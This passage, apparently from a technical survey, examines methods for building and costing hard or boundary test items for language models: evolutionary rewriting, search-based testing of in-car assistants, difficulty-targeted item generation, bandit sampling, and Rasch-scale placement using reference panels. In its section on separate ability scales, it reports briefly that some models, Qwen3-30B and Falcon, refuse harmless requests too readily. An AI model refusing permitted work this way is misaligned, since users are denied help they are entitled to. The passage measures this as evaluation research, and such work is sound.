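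The results for realism are weaker still. On 60 FinQA items, HARDEN's check and the participants agreed 51.7% of the time, about as often as random guesses would. The participants weren't reliable judges, since they accepted 60% of the real items and also 60% of the fakes written by GPT-3.5, an old and much weaker model. The check rejected all of those fakes. On PubMedQA, agreement was 85.0%, but the participants accepted 51 of the 60 items and the check accepted 58. A check that accepted every item would have agreed with the participants just as often.

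### Programming tasks and execution

With programming tasks, a tester can run code instead of relying only on a language model's opinion. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system in which a model first changes the reference solution so that the old method no longer works, then writes a problem statement and tests to match. Running the new solution supplies the expected outputs, whereas HARDEN keeps the old answer, which may no longer fit.

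For example, the original task might ask for the sum of part of a list. The new solution could handle many such requests while the numbers keep changing, which makes recalculating each sum from scratch too slow. The statement might still leave out a rule that the solution follows. To catch this, a language model writes a slow, simple program from the statement alone. The system compares the solution's outputs with that program's outputs and with a separate set of expected outputs, also based only on the statement. If the outputs disagree, the system tries to repair the item and discards it if that fails. It then tests each target model several times on each remaining item and keeps the item only if the pass rate is lower than on the original.

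The experiments used problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming. With GPT-5.4-mini as the rewriting model, three versions of the system tried to evolve the same 65 problems:

| Version | Problems with at least one accepted variant | Accepted variants judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45 | 97.7% |
| No memory of earlier attempts | 37 | 86.2% |
| Statement first, then solution | 29 | 79.3% |

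In the middle row, building on earlier successes and failures worked better than making separate one-step mutations, which is some of the evidence that HARDEN's experiments lack. However, Claude Opus 4.7 judged validity, so those figures depend on a language model.

Eight models had an average pass rate of 87.0% on 43 of the hard LiveCodeBench problems and 45.7% on the evolved versions. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which wrote the evolved versions, fell from 96.5% to 56.8%, so a model can write problems that it often fails itself.

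Training results provide indirect evidence that most of the problems are sound. The small open model gpt-oss-20b evolved problems it could already solve, then trained on them. Its score on a separate set of hard problems rose from 40.0% to 47.6%, compared with 45.1% after training on a larger set of original problems. Problems with faulty tests would be unlikely to have helped this much. But the 2.5-point difference comes from two training runs, and both scores are the highest reached during training.

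A lower pass rate on an evolved problem may reflect a skill that the original didn't require, rather than weakness in the original skill. Six expert programmers identified the kinds of algorithm each problem requires and found 19 kinds across the originals and 30 across the evolved problems. For nearly every original, the problems evolved from it introduced at least one kind that it didn't need.

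### Number against variety

A search that always builds on its hardest items may keep finding the same failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) measures the downside of preventing this. It tests assistants that help drivers find places or control functions in the car, including prototypes from BMW.

The search evolves combinations of features, such as the type of venue, its rating, politeness, slang and missing words. It starts from random combinations, and a language model turns each one into a request. Crossover swaps features between two combinations, so an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 might become a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.

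The basic version, STELLAR, rewards requests only for drawing poor replies. STELLAR-D also keeps an archive of failed requests. It adds a failed request only if its embedding is far enough from those already there, and new requests score higher the farther they are from the archive. The search also regularly replaces its least fit requests with random ones. STELLAR-DS draws several random candidates for each replacement and picks the one farthest from the archive.

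Sorokin and colleagues ran each method for two hours at a time. They then grouped all the failures by similarity and calculated the share of groups that each method reached, using equal numbers of failures from every method. The table gives averages over three language models for each system.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source navigation | 136 failures, 75% of groups | 89, 84% | 91, 86% | 50, 82% |
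| BMW navigation | 196 failures, 94% of groups | 143, 98% | 147, 99% | 125, 94% |
| Open-source car control | 90 failures, 47% of groups | 56, 47% | 50, 50% | 25, 54% |

On the open-source navigation system, STELLAR-DS found a third fewer failures but reached 11 percentage points more of the groups. That could be worthwhile for a developer looking for different faults to fix. On car control, it found 44% fewer failures and reached only 3 points more of the groups, and random requests reached more groups than any of the evolutionary searches.

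Because the samples were equal in size, these percentages measure variety per failure. STELLAR's full set of 196 failures on the BMW system may well include more groups than the table shows. An archive is therefore most useful to a tester who has time to examine only a few failures. Some of those failures may also be mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its F1 score on navigation replies was only 0.71, where 1 means that a judge misses no failures and raises no false alarms.

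### Aiming at a chosen difficulty

Sun and colleagues fill gaps in benchmarks with BenchFill, an evolutionary search for items of a chosen difficulty. This suits testers who want boundary items and have little use for the hardest possible variants. Sun and colleagues also prove two theorems that show why the spread of difficulties matters.

Their mismatch theorem limits how far an uneven spread can distort a comparison between two models. Let W be the average distance that the items would have to move along the difficulty axis to match the spread that the tester wants. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. The benchmark's estimate of the gap is then off by at most

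L × W.

If the true gap is larger than this, the benchmark is guaranteed to rank the two models correctly. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W is 0.164 if the tester wants an even spread. With L at 0.5, the error could be as large as 8.2 percentage points. The benchmark would still rank the models correctly if the true lead were 10 points, but a lead of 5 points could disappear or reverse. Sun and colleagues also prove that an even spread is the safest choice for a tester who doesn't know at which difficulties the models differ.

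A benchmark can miss an improvement that falls entirely within a gap between its items. The coverage theorem guarantees that if a model improves across a band of difficulty wider than the largest gap, at least one item falls inside the band, and enough repeated trials will reveal the change. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined, the largest gap covers at least a tenth of the difficulty range. AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, has five gaps that together cover half the range. Larger benchmarks can also have wide gaps, such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks and a largest gap covering 16.5% of the range.

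To fill a gap between difficulties of 0.4 and 0.6, BenchFill aims for 0.5 and repeats these steps for up to eight rounds:

1. Take the four known items with difficulties closest to 0.5.
2. Have the rewriting model write four variants of each. It sees the target difficulty and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties.
3. Estimate the difficulty of each variant by running it on a reference panel, and drop any variant whose answer GPT-5.4 judges to be wrong.
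4. Add the remaining variants to the known items, so that the closest ones can become parents in the next round.

A person reviews the variant closest to 0.5 before it joins the benchmark.

On the eight benchmarks that received three new items each, BenchFill reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by an average of 32.7%, close to the 35.1% that perfect placement would have achieved. A search with the same budget but randomly chosen parents reduced it by 17.5%, which is good evidence that choosing the right parents helps. BenchFill's selected items missed their target difficulty by an average of 0.005, compared with 0.048 for the random search. The true misses are probably larger, because BenchFill selects each item using the same noisy estimate that measures the miss.

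The same method could produce candidate boundary items for a single target model if the tester aimed at a difficulty equal to the model's ability. It also favours broken items less than a search for low pass rates would, because an item that every model fails ends up at the hard end of the scale, far from most target difficulties.

Some broken items could still get through. The Rasch formula sets an item's difficulty so that the expected number of passes across the panel equals the actual number. Suppose two models with abilities of 0 and 2 logits get ten trials each and pass 3 and 7 times. The estimated difficulty is 1 logit. If the weaker model instead passes all ten and the stronger one fails all ten, the estimate is the same because the total is the same, although something is probably wrong with the item. A tester can catch such cases by checking that the stronger models pass more often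 than the weaker ones.

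## How many queries each search needs

BenchFill runs every variant on a whole panel of models before it keeps one, so counting only its rewrites would greatly understate its cost. Other searches also have costs that are easy to miss, since a tester may have to pay for calls to the target model, a rewriting model, a judge and a reference panel. The calls to the target don't always cost the most.

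The cost also depends on the kind of item. When Wang and colleagues search for items with constraints, one program writes the items and another marks the replies, so only the calls to the target cost money. In their other three categories, a language model behind an API writes each item and marks every trial. Forty trials on one item then take one call to write the item, 40 to the target and 40 to mark the trials. If the test is whether the target sticks to a correct answer, a trial can run over several turns, and it then takes a call to the target for each turn but only one call to mark the last reply.

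### Trials near a pass rate of 50%

A trial on an item with a pass probability of 0.5 says the most about a model's ability, provided the tester already knows the item's difficulty. It says the least about whether the item's pass probability is above or below 0.5. Near 0.5, the standard error of a pass rate is about 0.5/sqrt(N). If the true probability lies a distance d from 0.5, and the tester wants that distance to equal two standard errors, the number of trials is

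N = 1/d².

Finding out whether an item's pass probability is above or below 0.5 takes about 100 trials if the probability is 0.6, 400 if it is 0.55, and 10,000 if it is 0.51. If it is exactly 0.5, the observed pass rate will never settle on one side, however many trials are run.

The two claims are compatible because estimating a model's ability is a different task from deciding which side of the boundary an item is on. A hundred trials on items that match the model's ability give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2 logits, and a hundred trials on one new item locate it relative to the model with the same precision. An ability estimate that is off by 0.2 logits is still useful, but an error of that size is too large to place an item that is only 0.1 logits from the boundary. An ability estimate can also pool the replies to many items, whereas each new item needs its own trials.

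### Sorting items and finding them

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, work out how many tries it takes to sort options into those above a threshold and those below it. A player has a fixed number of tries, T, to divide among K options with unknown average rewards. They compare this task to an exam, where everyone who reaches the pass mark passes, and the more familiar bandit problem of picking the best few options to a contest. For a tester, the options are test items, a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

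The player also chooses a tolerance, ε. Misplacing an option within ε of the threshold costs nothing, but misplacing any other option counts as a failure of the whole task. An option with average payoff μ has a gap of

Δ = |μ − threshold| + ε,

and the complexity of the task, H, is the sum of 1/Δ² over all the options. This is the 1/d² rule again, added up over the whole set. Locatelli and colleagues prove that, with enough tries, the probability of failure under the best possible algorithm shrinks exponentially with T/H. Even an algorithm that knew every gap in advance could improve only the constant in the exponent.

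Their own algorithm, called APT, achieves this rate with a simple rule:

1. Try every option once.
2. For each option, calculate sqrt(n) × (|average so far − threshold| + ε), where n is its number of tries.
3. Try the option with the lowest value, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tries run out.
4. Report every option whose average is at or above the threshold.

The value is low for options that the player has rarely tried or whose average is close to the threshold. Over time, the number of tries for each option becomes roughly proportional to 1/Δ². APT doesn't take T or H as an input, so a tester can stop it at any point.

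Suppose a tester has 100 items. The model passes 45 of them 95% of the time, 45 of them 5% of the time, and the other ten 50% of the time. With ε = 0.05, each of the 90 clear items has a gap of 0.5 and adds 4 to H. Each of the ten boundary items has a gap of 0.05 and adds 400, so together they account for 92% of the total H of 4,360. In the long run, APT gives a boundary item about 100 times as many trials as a clear one, even though misplacing a boundary item doesn't count as an error.

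The theorem shows how the number of trials needed grows, but its constants are too loose for choosing how many to run. In this example, APT's guarantee becomes meaningful only after about a million trials, yet ten trials per item, or 1,000 in all, would be enough to place all 90 clear items correctly more than 99% of the time.

A tester who wants boundary items is looking for the ten items that take the most queries to sort as above or below 0.5. Finding them is easier than sorting in some ways, because the tester doesn't have to decide which side a boundary item lies on and can discard any doubtful item if there are plenty of others. Wrongly rejecting a good item wastes only the trials already run on it.

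Showing that an item's pass probability is close to 0.5 still takes many trials, because the tester has to rule out values on both sides. For an item at exactly 0.5, putting both 0.4 and 0.6 two standard errors away takes about 100 trials, and doing the same for 0.45 and 0.55 takes about 400. Wang and colleagues use only 40, so an item with a true pass probability of 0.6 has about a 30% chance of scoring within their narrower band, from 0.45 to 0.55.

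### Fourteen trials, then 26 more

Dropping bad candidates early accounts for most of the queries saved in a search for boundary items. Wang and colleagues require that at least one of their nine panel models pass an anchor item between 20% and 80% of the time, and they derive their cut-off for dropping candidates from this rule. Running 40 trials on each of the nine models takes 360 calls per item, and many of those calls go to items that every model always passes or always fails.

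They therefore start with a smaller number of trials, n, on each model, and drop the item if no model gives mixed results. The danger is that they drop an item they should have kept. In the worst case, one model has a pass probability of 0.2, at the very edge of the range, and the other eight never pass. They lose the item if that one model fails all n trials, which has a probability of 0.8^n. They accept a risk of up to 5%:

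0.8^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4.

The first round needs at least 14 trials per model, which puts the risk of losing a useful item at 0.8^14, or about 0.044. That risk drops to 1 in 8,192 if the one useful model has a pass probability of 0.5. Items that survive get 26 more trials per model, for a total of 40.

Wang and colleagues also considered dropping an item when every model had at most one reply that differed from the rest. This rule catches more bad items, but it needs 22 trials to keep the risk below 5%, and the average saving falls from 15.0% to 12.1%.

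The first 14 trials on nine models take 126 calls per item, and the other 26 take 234. If a share s of the items survives the first 14 trials, each item takes 126 + 234s calls on average. In the constraint category, 48% survive, which cuts the average from 360 calls to 239, or by 33.5%. The reduction is 11.9% for refusing harmful requests, 11.0% for answering harmless ones, and only 3.5% for sticking to a correct answer, where 95% of the items survive. Wang and colleagues calculated these reductions from the models' measured pass rates.

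A search on a single target should save more, because one model gives unanimous results far more often than nine do. The average number of calls per boundary item is

(14 + 26s)/f,

where s is the share of candidates that survive the first 14 trials and f is the share that the search finally saves. Suppose a fifth of the candidates survive and one in 20 ends up as a boundary item. Each boundary item then costs 384 calls, compared with 800 if every candidate got 40 trials. If a bandit raised the final share to one in five, with half of the candidates surviving, the cost would fall to 135 calls. Wang and colleagues report neither share for their searches.

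They also describe a stricter cut-off, which would change these figures. It rejects an item if its pass rate after 14 trials is outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. This drops an item with a pass probability of 0.8 about 87% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule based on unanimous replies. But it also drops 18% of items with a pass probability of exactly 0.5. A search can easily replace those items because it has millions of possible combinations to choose from, but the cut-off would be a worse choice for a tester with a few hundred fixed items.

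### Totals from the published settings

The totals below were calculated from published settings. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kumaran and colleagues report how many calls their searches made. The table leaves out calls to a judge, which add one call per trial when a language model marks the replies.

| Search | Calls to the target | Calls to the panel | Rewriting and checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
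| Bisection of 1,024 ranked items, 40 trials a step | 400 | 0 | 0 | One position in the ranking |
| Adaptive test with an existing bank, 40 trials an item | Up to about 2,000 | 0 | 0 | An ability estimate |
| Skill-Guided Boundary Search | 2,000 for 50 items at best, 40,000 for 1,000 rounds at most | 0 | Up to 1,000 rewrites, or none for constraints | Up to 50 candidate boundary items |
| Placing 50 new items on the shared scale | 0 | 18,000 | 0 | 50 difficulties |
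| Building the first item bank, per category | 0 | About 180,000 before early rejection | Up to 500 rewrites, or none for constraints | 183 to 416 anchor items |
| HARDEN, one original item | Up to 440 | 0 | Up to 44 rewrites and 264 checks | At most one harder variant |

Bisection needs only ten steps, but the last few are largely wasted. Suppose the 1,024 items are evenly spaced over 8 logits and follow the Rasch formula. Near the boundary, the pass probabilities of neighbouring items then differ by only about 0.002. By the 1/d² rule, showing that an item's pass probability differs from 0.5 by that amount takes about 262,000 trials.

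If the ranking is right, a tester who only wants items near the boundary can stop after five steps and 200 calls. That leaves 32 items, all with pass probabilities within about 0.06 of 0.5 if every step went the right way. With 40 trials per step, a step is likely to go the wrong way only at an item already close to the boundary, where the error does little harm.

The adaptive test starts with five items spread across the difficulty range and stops when the ability estimate changes by less than 0.02 logits for three items in a row. Wang and colleagues give the maximum as 50 items in one place and 55 in another, so at 40 calls per item the limit is 2,000 or 2,200 calls. Running the whole item bank on the target model would take between 7,320 and 16,640 calls.

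ATLAS, by comparison, needs only about 41 calls on HellaSwag because it asks each question once. Wang and colleagues repeat each item to distinguish a poor fit of the Rasch formula from bad luck. Suppose the formula predicts a pass probability of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8. The usual measure of misfit is a squared error that averages 1 when the formula is right. With one trial, it rises to about 1.36, which is inside the range test designers normally accept. With 40 trials, it rises to about 15.

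The extra trials improve the ability estimate less. With 50 well-matched items, sampling noise would produce a standard error of about 0.045 logits. But for models within the panel's range, the adaptive estimates differed from the whole-bank estimates by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. Some tests may have stopped well before 50 items, which would explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from items that are unusually hard or easy for a particular model, and more trials on the same items can't remove that error.

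A boundary search takes the minimum of 2,000 calls only if every candidate succeeds. Even if every candidate had a pass probability of exactly 0.5, only 57% would land in the narrower band, so finding 50 would take about 88 candidates and 3,500 calls. The search reaches the maximum of 40,000 calls only if none of the 1,000 candidates fails the first 14 trials. If nine in ten failed them, the same number of rounds would take 16,600 calls.

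Placing the 50 new items on the shared scale takes 40 trials of each item on each of the nine panel models, or 18,000 calls in addition to those for the search. To avoid triggering these calls by accident, Wang and colleagues create new items only after the ability estimate has been too far outside the panel's range twice in a row. A tester who only wants boundary items for one model can skip the panel.

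HARDEN's 440 target calls come from four generations of 11 variants with ten trials each. One more reply per variant, at temperature 0, brings the maximum to 484. HARDEN also has to run the original item. The 264 checks are three verdicts on correctness and three on realism for each variant, but the actual number is usually lower because only variants that pass the correctness check are checked for realism. HARDEN also needs calls to extract the information that a variant must preserve. The 44 rewrites take only four requests, since the rewriting model writes all 11 variants of a generation at once.

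The number of calls is a poor measure of how long a search takes, because some calls can run at the same time. A tester can run all 40 trials on one item at once, but bisection can't choose its next item until they finish. Bisection therefore has ten rounds of waiting, the adaptive test has up to about 50, and HARDEN has four generations, each with several stages. A boundary search could have 1,000 rounds. Some of Wang and colleagues' searches finished with 51 or 52 items instead of 50, so they seem to have run several candidates at once. This saves time, but the bandit then has to choose some candidates before it has the latest results.

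### The price of longer replies

Kumaran and colleagues give token counts for estimating the cost of a HARDEN search. They tried 15 items per benchmark with the target model's reasoning on and off. On FinQA, the smallest model used 864 tokens per reply without reasoning and about 3,200 with it. On PubMedQA, turning reasoning on raised the middle-sized model's count from 228 tokens per reply to about 1,900.

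Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens:

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Tokens per reply | 440 replies | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Off | 864 | $3.80 | $760 |
| FinQA | On | 3,200 | $14.08 | $2,816 |
| PubMedQA | Off | 228 | $1.00 | $201 |
| PubMedQA | On | 1,900 | $8.36 | $1,672 |

The cost changes in proportion to the price, but at any price reasoning multiplies it by 3.7 on FinQA and 8.3 on PubMedQA. The extra tokens didn't clearly improve accuracy, which fell from 76.7% to 73.3% on FinQA and rose from 46.7% to 50.0% on PubMedQA. With two replies per item, both changes could be chance. Kumaran and colleagues turned reasoning off for their experiments. Testers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra, so a budget based on short replies could be several times too low.

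These figures also leave out the prompts. A FinQA prompt contains text and a table from a company report, and the tester must resend it for every trial. The checks could cost even more. Claude Opus 4.8 performs them at high reasoning effort and may write up to 16,384 tokens each time. If it averaged 2,000 tokens at the same price per token, 264 checks would cost $5.28 per original item, more than the FinQA replies without reasoning.

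HARDEN checks each variant before running the target on it. That order makes sense when the target is expensive, because rejected variants use no trials. When the target is a small, cheap model and the checker is a large one, the search would probably save money by running ten trials on every variant first, then checking only those with a pass rate low enough to keep.

### Different results for similar bills

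A boundary search that uses its maximum of 40,000 target calls to find all 50 items averages 800 calls per item. HARDEN uses up to 450 calls per original item, including ten on the original itself, and makes 52.4% of the items harder, so it needs up to about 860 calls per success. For a similar number of calls, the boundary search produces new items with pass rates near 50%, while HARDEN produces variants of existing items that may still have a pass rate of 80%.

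The adaptive test seems to need few calls partly because the table lists the calls for building its item bank separately. With early rejection, building a bank takes about 120,000 panel calls for the constraint category and 174,000 for sticking to a correct answer. If the constraint bank is later used to test 100 models, it adds 1,200 calls per model. Someone testing only one model would need the entire bank for it, and would do better to search for boundary items directly.

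Failure searches seem to need even fewer queries because they usually ask each question once. In their search on meeting assistants, Khairy and colleagues ask up to 200 questions about a transcript. GPT-5.2-chat has a failure rate of 5.2%, which gives about ten failures. Running 40 trials on each of those ten would take another 400 target calls, twice as many as the search itself. Cost ratios between failure searches can also mislead, as with the 599-fold saving that Song and colleagues claim for SEA.

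Kumaran and colleagues ask whether HARDEN improves on single rewrites by enough to justify its extra cost, but they don't report the cost of either. Testing a single rewrite takes ten trials on the new item and ten on the original, and single rewrites made 12.7% of the items harder. That is about 160 target calls per success, less than a fifth of HARDEN's maximum. A tester with thousands of items might therefore make more of them harder for the same money by rewriting each one once. But many of those successes would be small drops in the pass rate, and some would be due to chance, since single rewrites hardly lowered average accuracy on any of the three benchmarks.

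## Whether found items stay hard on retest and for other models

A set of boundary items can also include the wrong items by chance. An item with a true pass probability of 0.3 should pass about 12 of 40 trials, but in about 11.5% of tests it passes between 16 and 24, which puts it inside the wider of the two bands that Wang and colleagues use (0.4 to 0.6). It falls inside the narrower band (0.45 to 0.55) in about 3% of tests.

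### Selection by luck

An error rate of 11.5% does little harm if near misses are rare, but in most searches they probably outnumber the true boundary items. Suppose a search runs 40 trials on each of 1,000 candidates. Fifty have a pass probability of 0.5, 300 have one of 0.3, and the model nearly always passes or fails the other 650.

| True pass probability | Candidates | In the band after 40 trials | Still in the band after 40 fresh trials |
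|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 42 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 35 | 4 |
| Near 0 or 1 | 650 | 0 | 0 |

The search accepts 77 items, of which 35 (45%) are not boundary items. These 35 can't be identified from their pass rates in the trials that got them accepted, because those rates averaged 0.43.

The tester can correct this by running each accepted item again and ignoring the first set of trials. In this example, the average pass rate of the 77 items falls from 0.47 to 0.41 on the retest. If the tester also drops every item whose retest pass rate falls outside the band, about 40 remain, and only a tenth of those have a true pass probability of 0.3. The retest takes about 3,100 calls, while the search could take up to 40,000. But dropping items based on the retest is a second selection, so an unbiased estimate for the final set needs a third set of trials.

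The average pass rate can stay stable on a retest even if many items are not near the boundary. If half of the 300 near misses had a pass probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, the average would be 0.5 both times. The retest pass rates of this mixture would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with about 0.08 for true boundary items.

Wang and colleagues may have run such a retest, because they ran the found items on nine panel models that included the search's own target. They describe the target's results as observations rather than replays of the search's rewards, and report that these results spread around 0.5 by about as much as sampling noise would produce. The trials that admitted the items would have a smaller spread, about 0.06, because the band cuts off the extremes. Taken literally, the description therefore fits new trials on true boundary items. But they don't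 give a figure for the spread or say explicitly that the trials were new.

The same remedy applies to HARDEN and BenchFill, which also pick winners by a noisy score. With HARDEN, a tester should rerun both the winning variant and the original before claiming that one is harder.

### Placing a new item on a shared scale

A retest can confirm that an item lies at the target's boundary, meaning the target passes it half the time, but it doesn't show how hard the item is for other models. Under the Rasch formula, the difficulty of such an item equals the target's ability, but both could be −2 or both could be 3. Adding the same amount to the target's ability and to every item's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no number of replies from the target can determine their actual values.

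The target's replies to anchor items place it on the scale, but only roughly if it falls outside the panel's range. A tester who sets each new item's difficulty to the target's estimated ability cannot then use the item to correct that estimate.

Wang and colleagues therefore bring in the reference panel:

1. Fit the abilities of the nine panel models and the difficulties of the anchor items together, with the average ability set to 0, and then freeze both.
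2. Run each new item 40 times on every panel model. With the abilities frozen, find the difficulty that best explains the passes.
3. Freeze that difficulty too, and re-estimate the target's ability from its replies to the anchor items and the new items.

Suppose three panel models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and pass a new item 5, 11 and 20 times out of 40. An item of difficulty 1 would produce about 4.8, 10.8 and 20 passes, so the new item's difficulty is about 1. If the target also passes it half the time, that suggests the target's ability is about 1. The difficulty estimate doesn't use the target's replies, so luck in the search can't distort it.

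Luck can still distort the third step, because Wang and colleagues seem to reuse the target's replies from the search when they re-estimate its ability. An item with a true pass probability of 0.3 and a recorded pass rate of 0.43 would by itself put the ability estimate more than half a logit too high. Using new trials on the target for the re-estimate would prevent this.

Sun and colleagues used the same procedure to place BenchFill's variants, with a panel of 12 models ranging from 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They divided a public leaderboard into intervals and took one model from each, plus a few more from the top and bottom. They then repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time, and report that the results support 12 models as enough for stable difficulty estimates. For benchmarks in which models carry out tasks with tools, they used published results from 15 to 66 commercial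 models.

### Leaving one model out of the panel

A shared scale is only useful if it doesn't depend too much on which models are on the panel. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each of their nine models in turn, refitting the anchor difficulties from the other eight, and using the new difficulties to estimate the removed model's ability. All shifts in the table are in logits, the unit of the Rasch scale.

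| | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Following constraints | Keeping to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 293 | 299 | 183 | 416 |
| Lowest rank correlation of difficulties | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Median shift in difficulty | 0.115 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Median shift expected from sampling noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Shift that 5% of cases exceed | 0.438 | 0.343 | 0.519 | 0.500 |
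| Largest shift in a removed model's ability | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.082 |

The rankings of the items and the models hardly changed. The largest change in ability, 0.082 logits, would move a pass probability of 0.5 by only 0.02.

The difficulties themselves were less stable. To estimate how much they would shift by chance, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 sets of results in which the Rasch formula held exactly, and repeated the whole test on each. The real median shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones. An item's difficulty therefore depends partly on which models were tested, which would not happen if models differed only in ability.

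In every category, at least one item moved by more than 10 logits, probably because of the filter for anchor items. The filter keeps an item even if only one panel model gives mixed results on it. If that model is removed from the panel, the remaining eight may all pass every trial or all fail every trial, and then no finite difficulty fits the results.

The test is also mild. It removes only one of the nine models at a time, and the anchor items had already been chosen using all nine. The panel includes three Qwen models and three Gemma models, so removing one of these leaves two closely related models in the panel. Wang and colleagues say that the results don't show what would happen with a different panel.

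The fitting method also affects the difficulty estimates. A second standard method ranked the items in nearly the same order as the main one, with rank correlations of at least 0.994. But in three of the four categories, the main method placed the difficulties about a tenth closer together than the second did. A difficulty of 2 logits on one team's scale may therefore not match a difficulty of 2 logits on another's, even when both teams use the Rasch formula.

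### Five models from outside the panel

Wang and colleagues also placed five models from families not in the panel. The table shows their abilities based on all the anchor items, with values outside the panel's range in bold.

| | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Following constraints | Keeping to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's range | −0.76 to 1.05 | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.25 to 0.96 | −2.44 to 2.18 |
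| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| granite-4.1-8b | 0.30 | −0.54 | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| phi-4 | **2.19** | −0.25 | −0.83 | 1.35 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | **1.78** | −1.18 | 0.37 | **3.13** |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | **3.60** | **−2.20** | **1.38** | **2.47** |

Seven of the 20 results fall outside the range, although none of these models has more than 14 billion parameters and the panel includes models with up to 72 billion. A tester can't assume that a small model's results will fall within the range of a panel of large models.

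Within the range, the short adaptive test came fairly close to the whole anchor bank, as the query counts above showed. Outside it, the average difference rose to 0.74 logits for refusing harmful requests and 0.71 for keeping to a correct answer. Wang and colleagues report what happened when they added new boundary items in six of the seven cases outside the range:

| Model and category | Whole bank | Short test | Whole bank and new items | Short test and new items |
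|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, refusing harmful requests | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Falcon, answering harmless requests | −2.20 | −1.81 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
| Falcon, following constraints | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, keeping to a correct answer | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

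The panel placed nearly all the new items. At most three per case dropped out because the panel's results on them were too one-sided. With the new items, the average difference between the short test and the whole bank fell from 0.68 to 0.31 logits, but some of that drop occurs simply because both estimates now share about 50 items. The difference hardly changed for phi-4 and grew for Falcon on constraints.

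Falcon's constraint result is the most troubling. Adding 49 new items to the whole bank raised its estimated ability from 1.38 to 1.76, yet the stated standard error of the new estimate is 0.028. If the formula and the difficulties were right, the new items should have moved the estimate by only a few hundredths of a logit. The standard error covers only sampling noise in the target's replies and treats every item difficulty as exact, so the estimate is much less precise than the standard error implies.

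None of these comparisons uses an outside standard. The short test and the whole bank depend on the same anchor difficulties, so they can agree and both be wrong. A stronger check would be to estimate a model's ability from some of the items and predict its pass rates on the rest. Wang and colleagues define measures for this check but report no results for the five models.

### Other families and reasoning models

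Cui and colleagues provide more direct evidence that difficulty carries across model families. They edited questions, for instance by changing the number of quantities a solver must track, and ran the original and edited versions on up to 17 models from several families.

| | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy after edits meant to make questions harder | 45.0% to 29.8% | 60.6% to 36.8% |
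| Models that lost accuracy | 14 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Average accuracy after edits meant to make questions easier | 25.6% to 57.8% | 36.8% to 65.3% |
| Models that gained accuracy | 16 of 17 | 16 of 16 |

The three models whose accuracy rose after the harder edits on GSM8K started near or below 15%, so they had little room to fall. Broken items could explain some of the losses in accuracy, but not easily the gains.

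These edits followed general ideas about difficulty and did not depend on any one model's failures. A search, however, chooses items for their effect on one target, so it may find quirks of that target. The uneven transfer of failures between the meeting assistants suggests that this happens. HARDEN's results don't show how often, because its reported accuracies are for the models that the variants evolved against. The evidence on edits is also limited, since all of the models in Cui and colleagues' experiment had fewer than 30 billion parameters. About 29% of the edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder failed to lower average accuracy, so such edits raise difficulty much more reliably for a set of items than for a single one.

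The two phi-4 models give limited evidence of what changes when a model learns to reason at length before it answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was 1.8 logits better than phi-4 at keeping to a correct answer and 1.2 better at following constraints, but 0.4 worse at refusing harmful requests and 0.9 worse at answering harmless ones. The 1.2 figure probably understates its ability to follow constraints, because 48.5% of its replies hit the length limit and those passed 45 percentage points less often than the rest.

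This comparison shows where two models fall on scales built mostly from models without such training. One pair of models can't show whether the items keep the same order of difficulty for reasoning models. Reasoning might help greatly with an item that requires counting words and hardly at all with one that requires an obscure fact. If so, the order would change, and a panel with too few reasoning models would misplace both items.

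### One scale or several abilities

Nobody in this debate expects one number to cover everything a model does. Wang and colleagues keep a separate scale for each category, which their results justify. Of the models in the panel, Qwen3-30B is the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones, probably because it refuses too readily. Falcon shows the same pattern more strongly. Averaging the two abilities would make either model look unremarkable.

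The dispute is about whether one number is enough within a category. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the Rasch formula with four richer ones on the hidden tenth of the anchor results. Two add parameters for discrimination and guessing, and the other two give each model two or three abilities. They scored each formula by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the formula assigned higher probabilities to the actual results.

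| Formula | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Following constraints | Keeping to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 7,231 | **6,191** | **3,537** | **7,136** |
| With discrimination | 7,284 | 6,913 | 3,979 | 7,819 |
| With discrimination and guessing | **6,843** | 6,684 | 3,644 | 7,547 |
| Two abilities | 13,779 | 10,990 | 5,331 | 10,034 |
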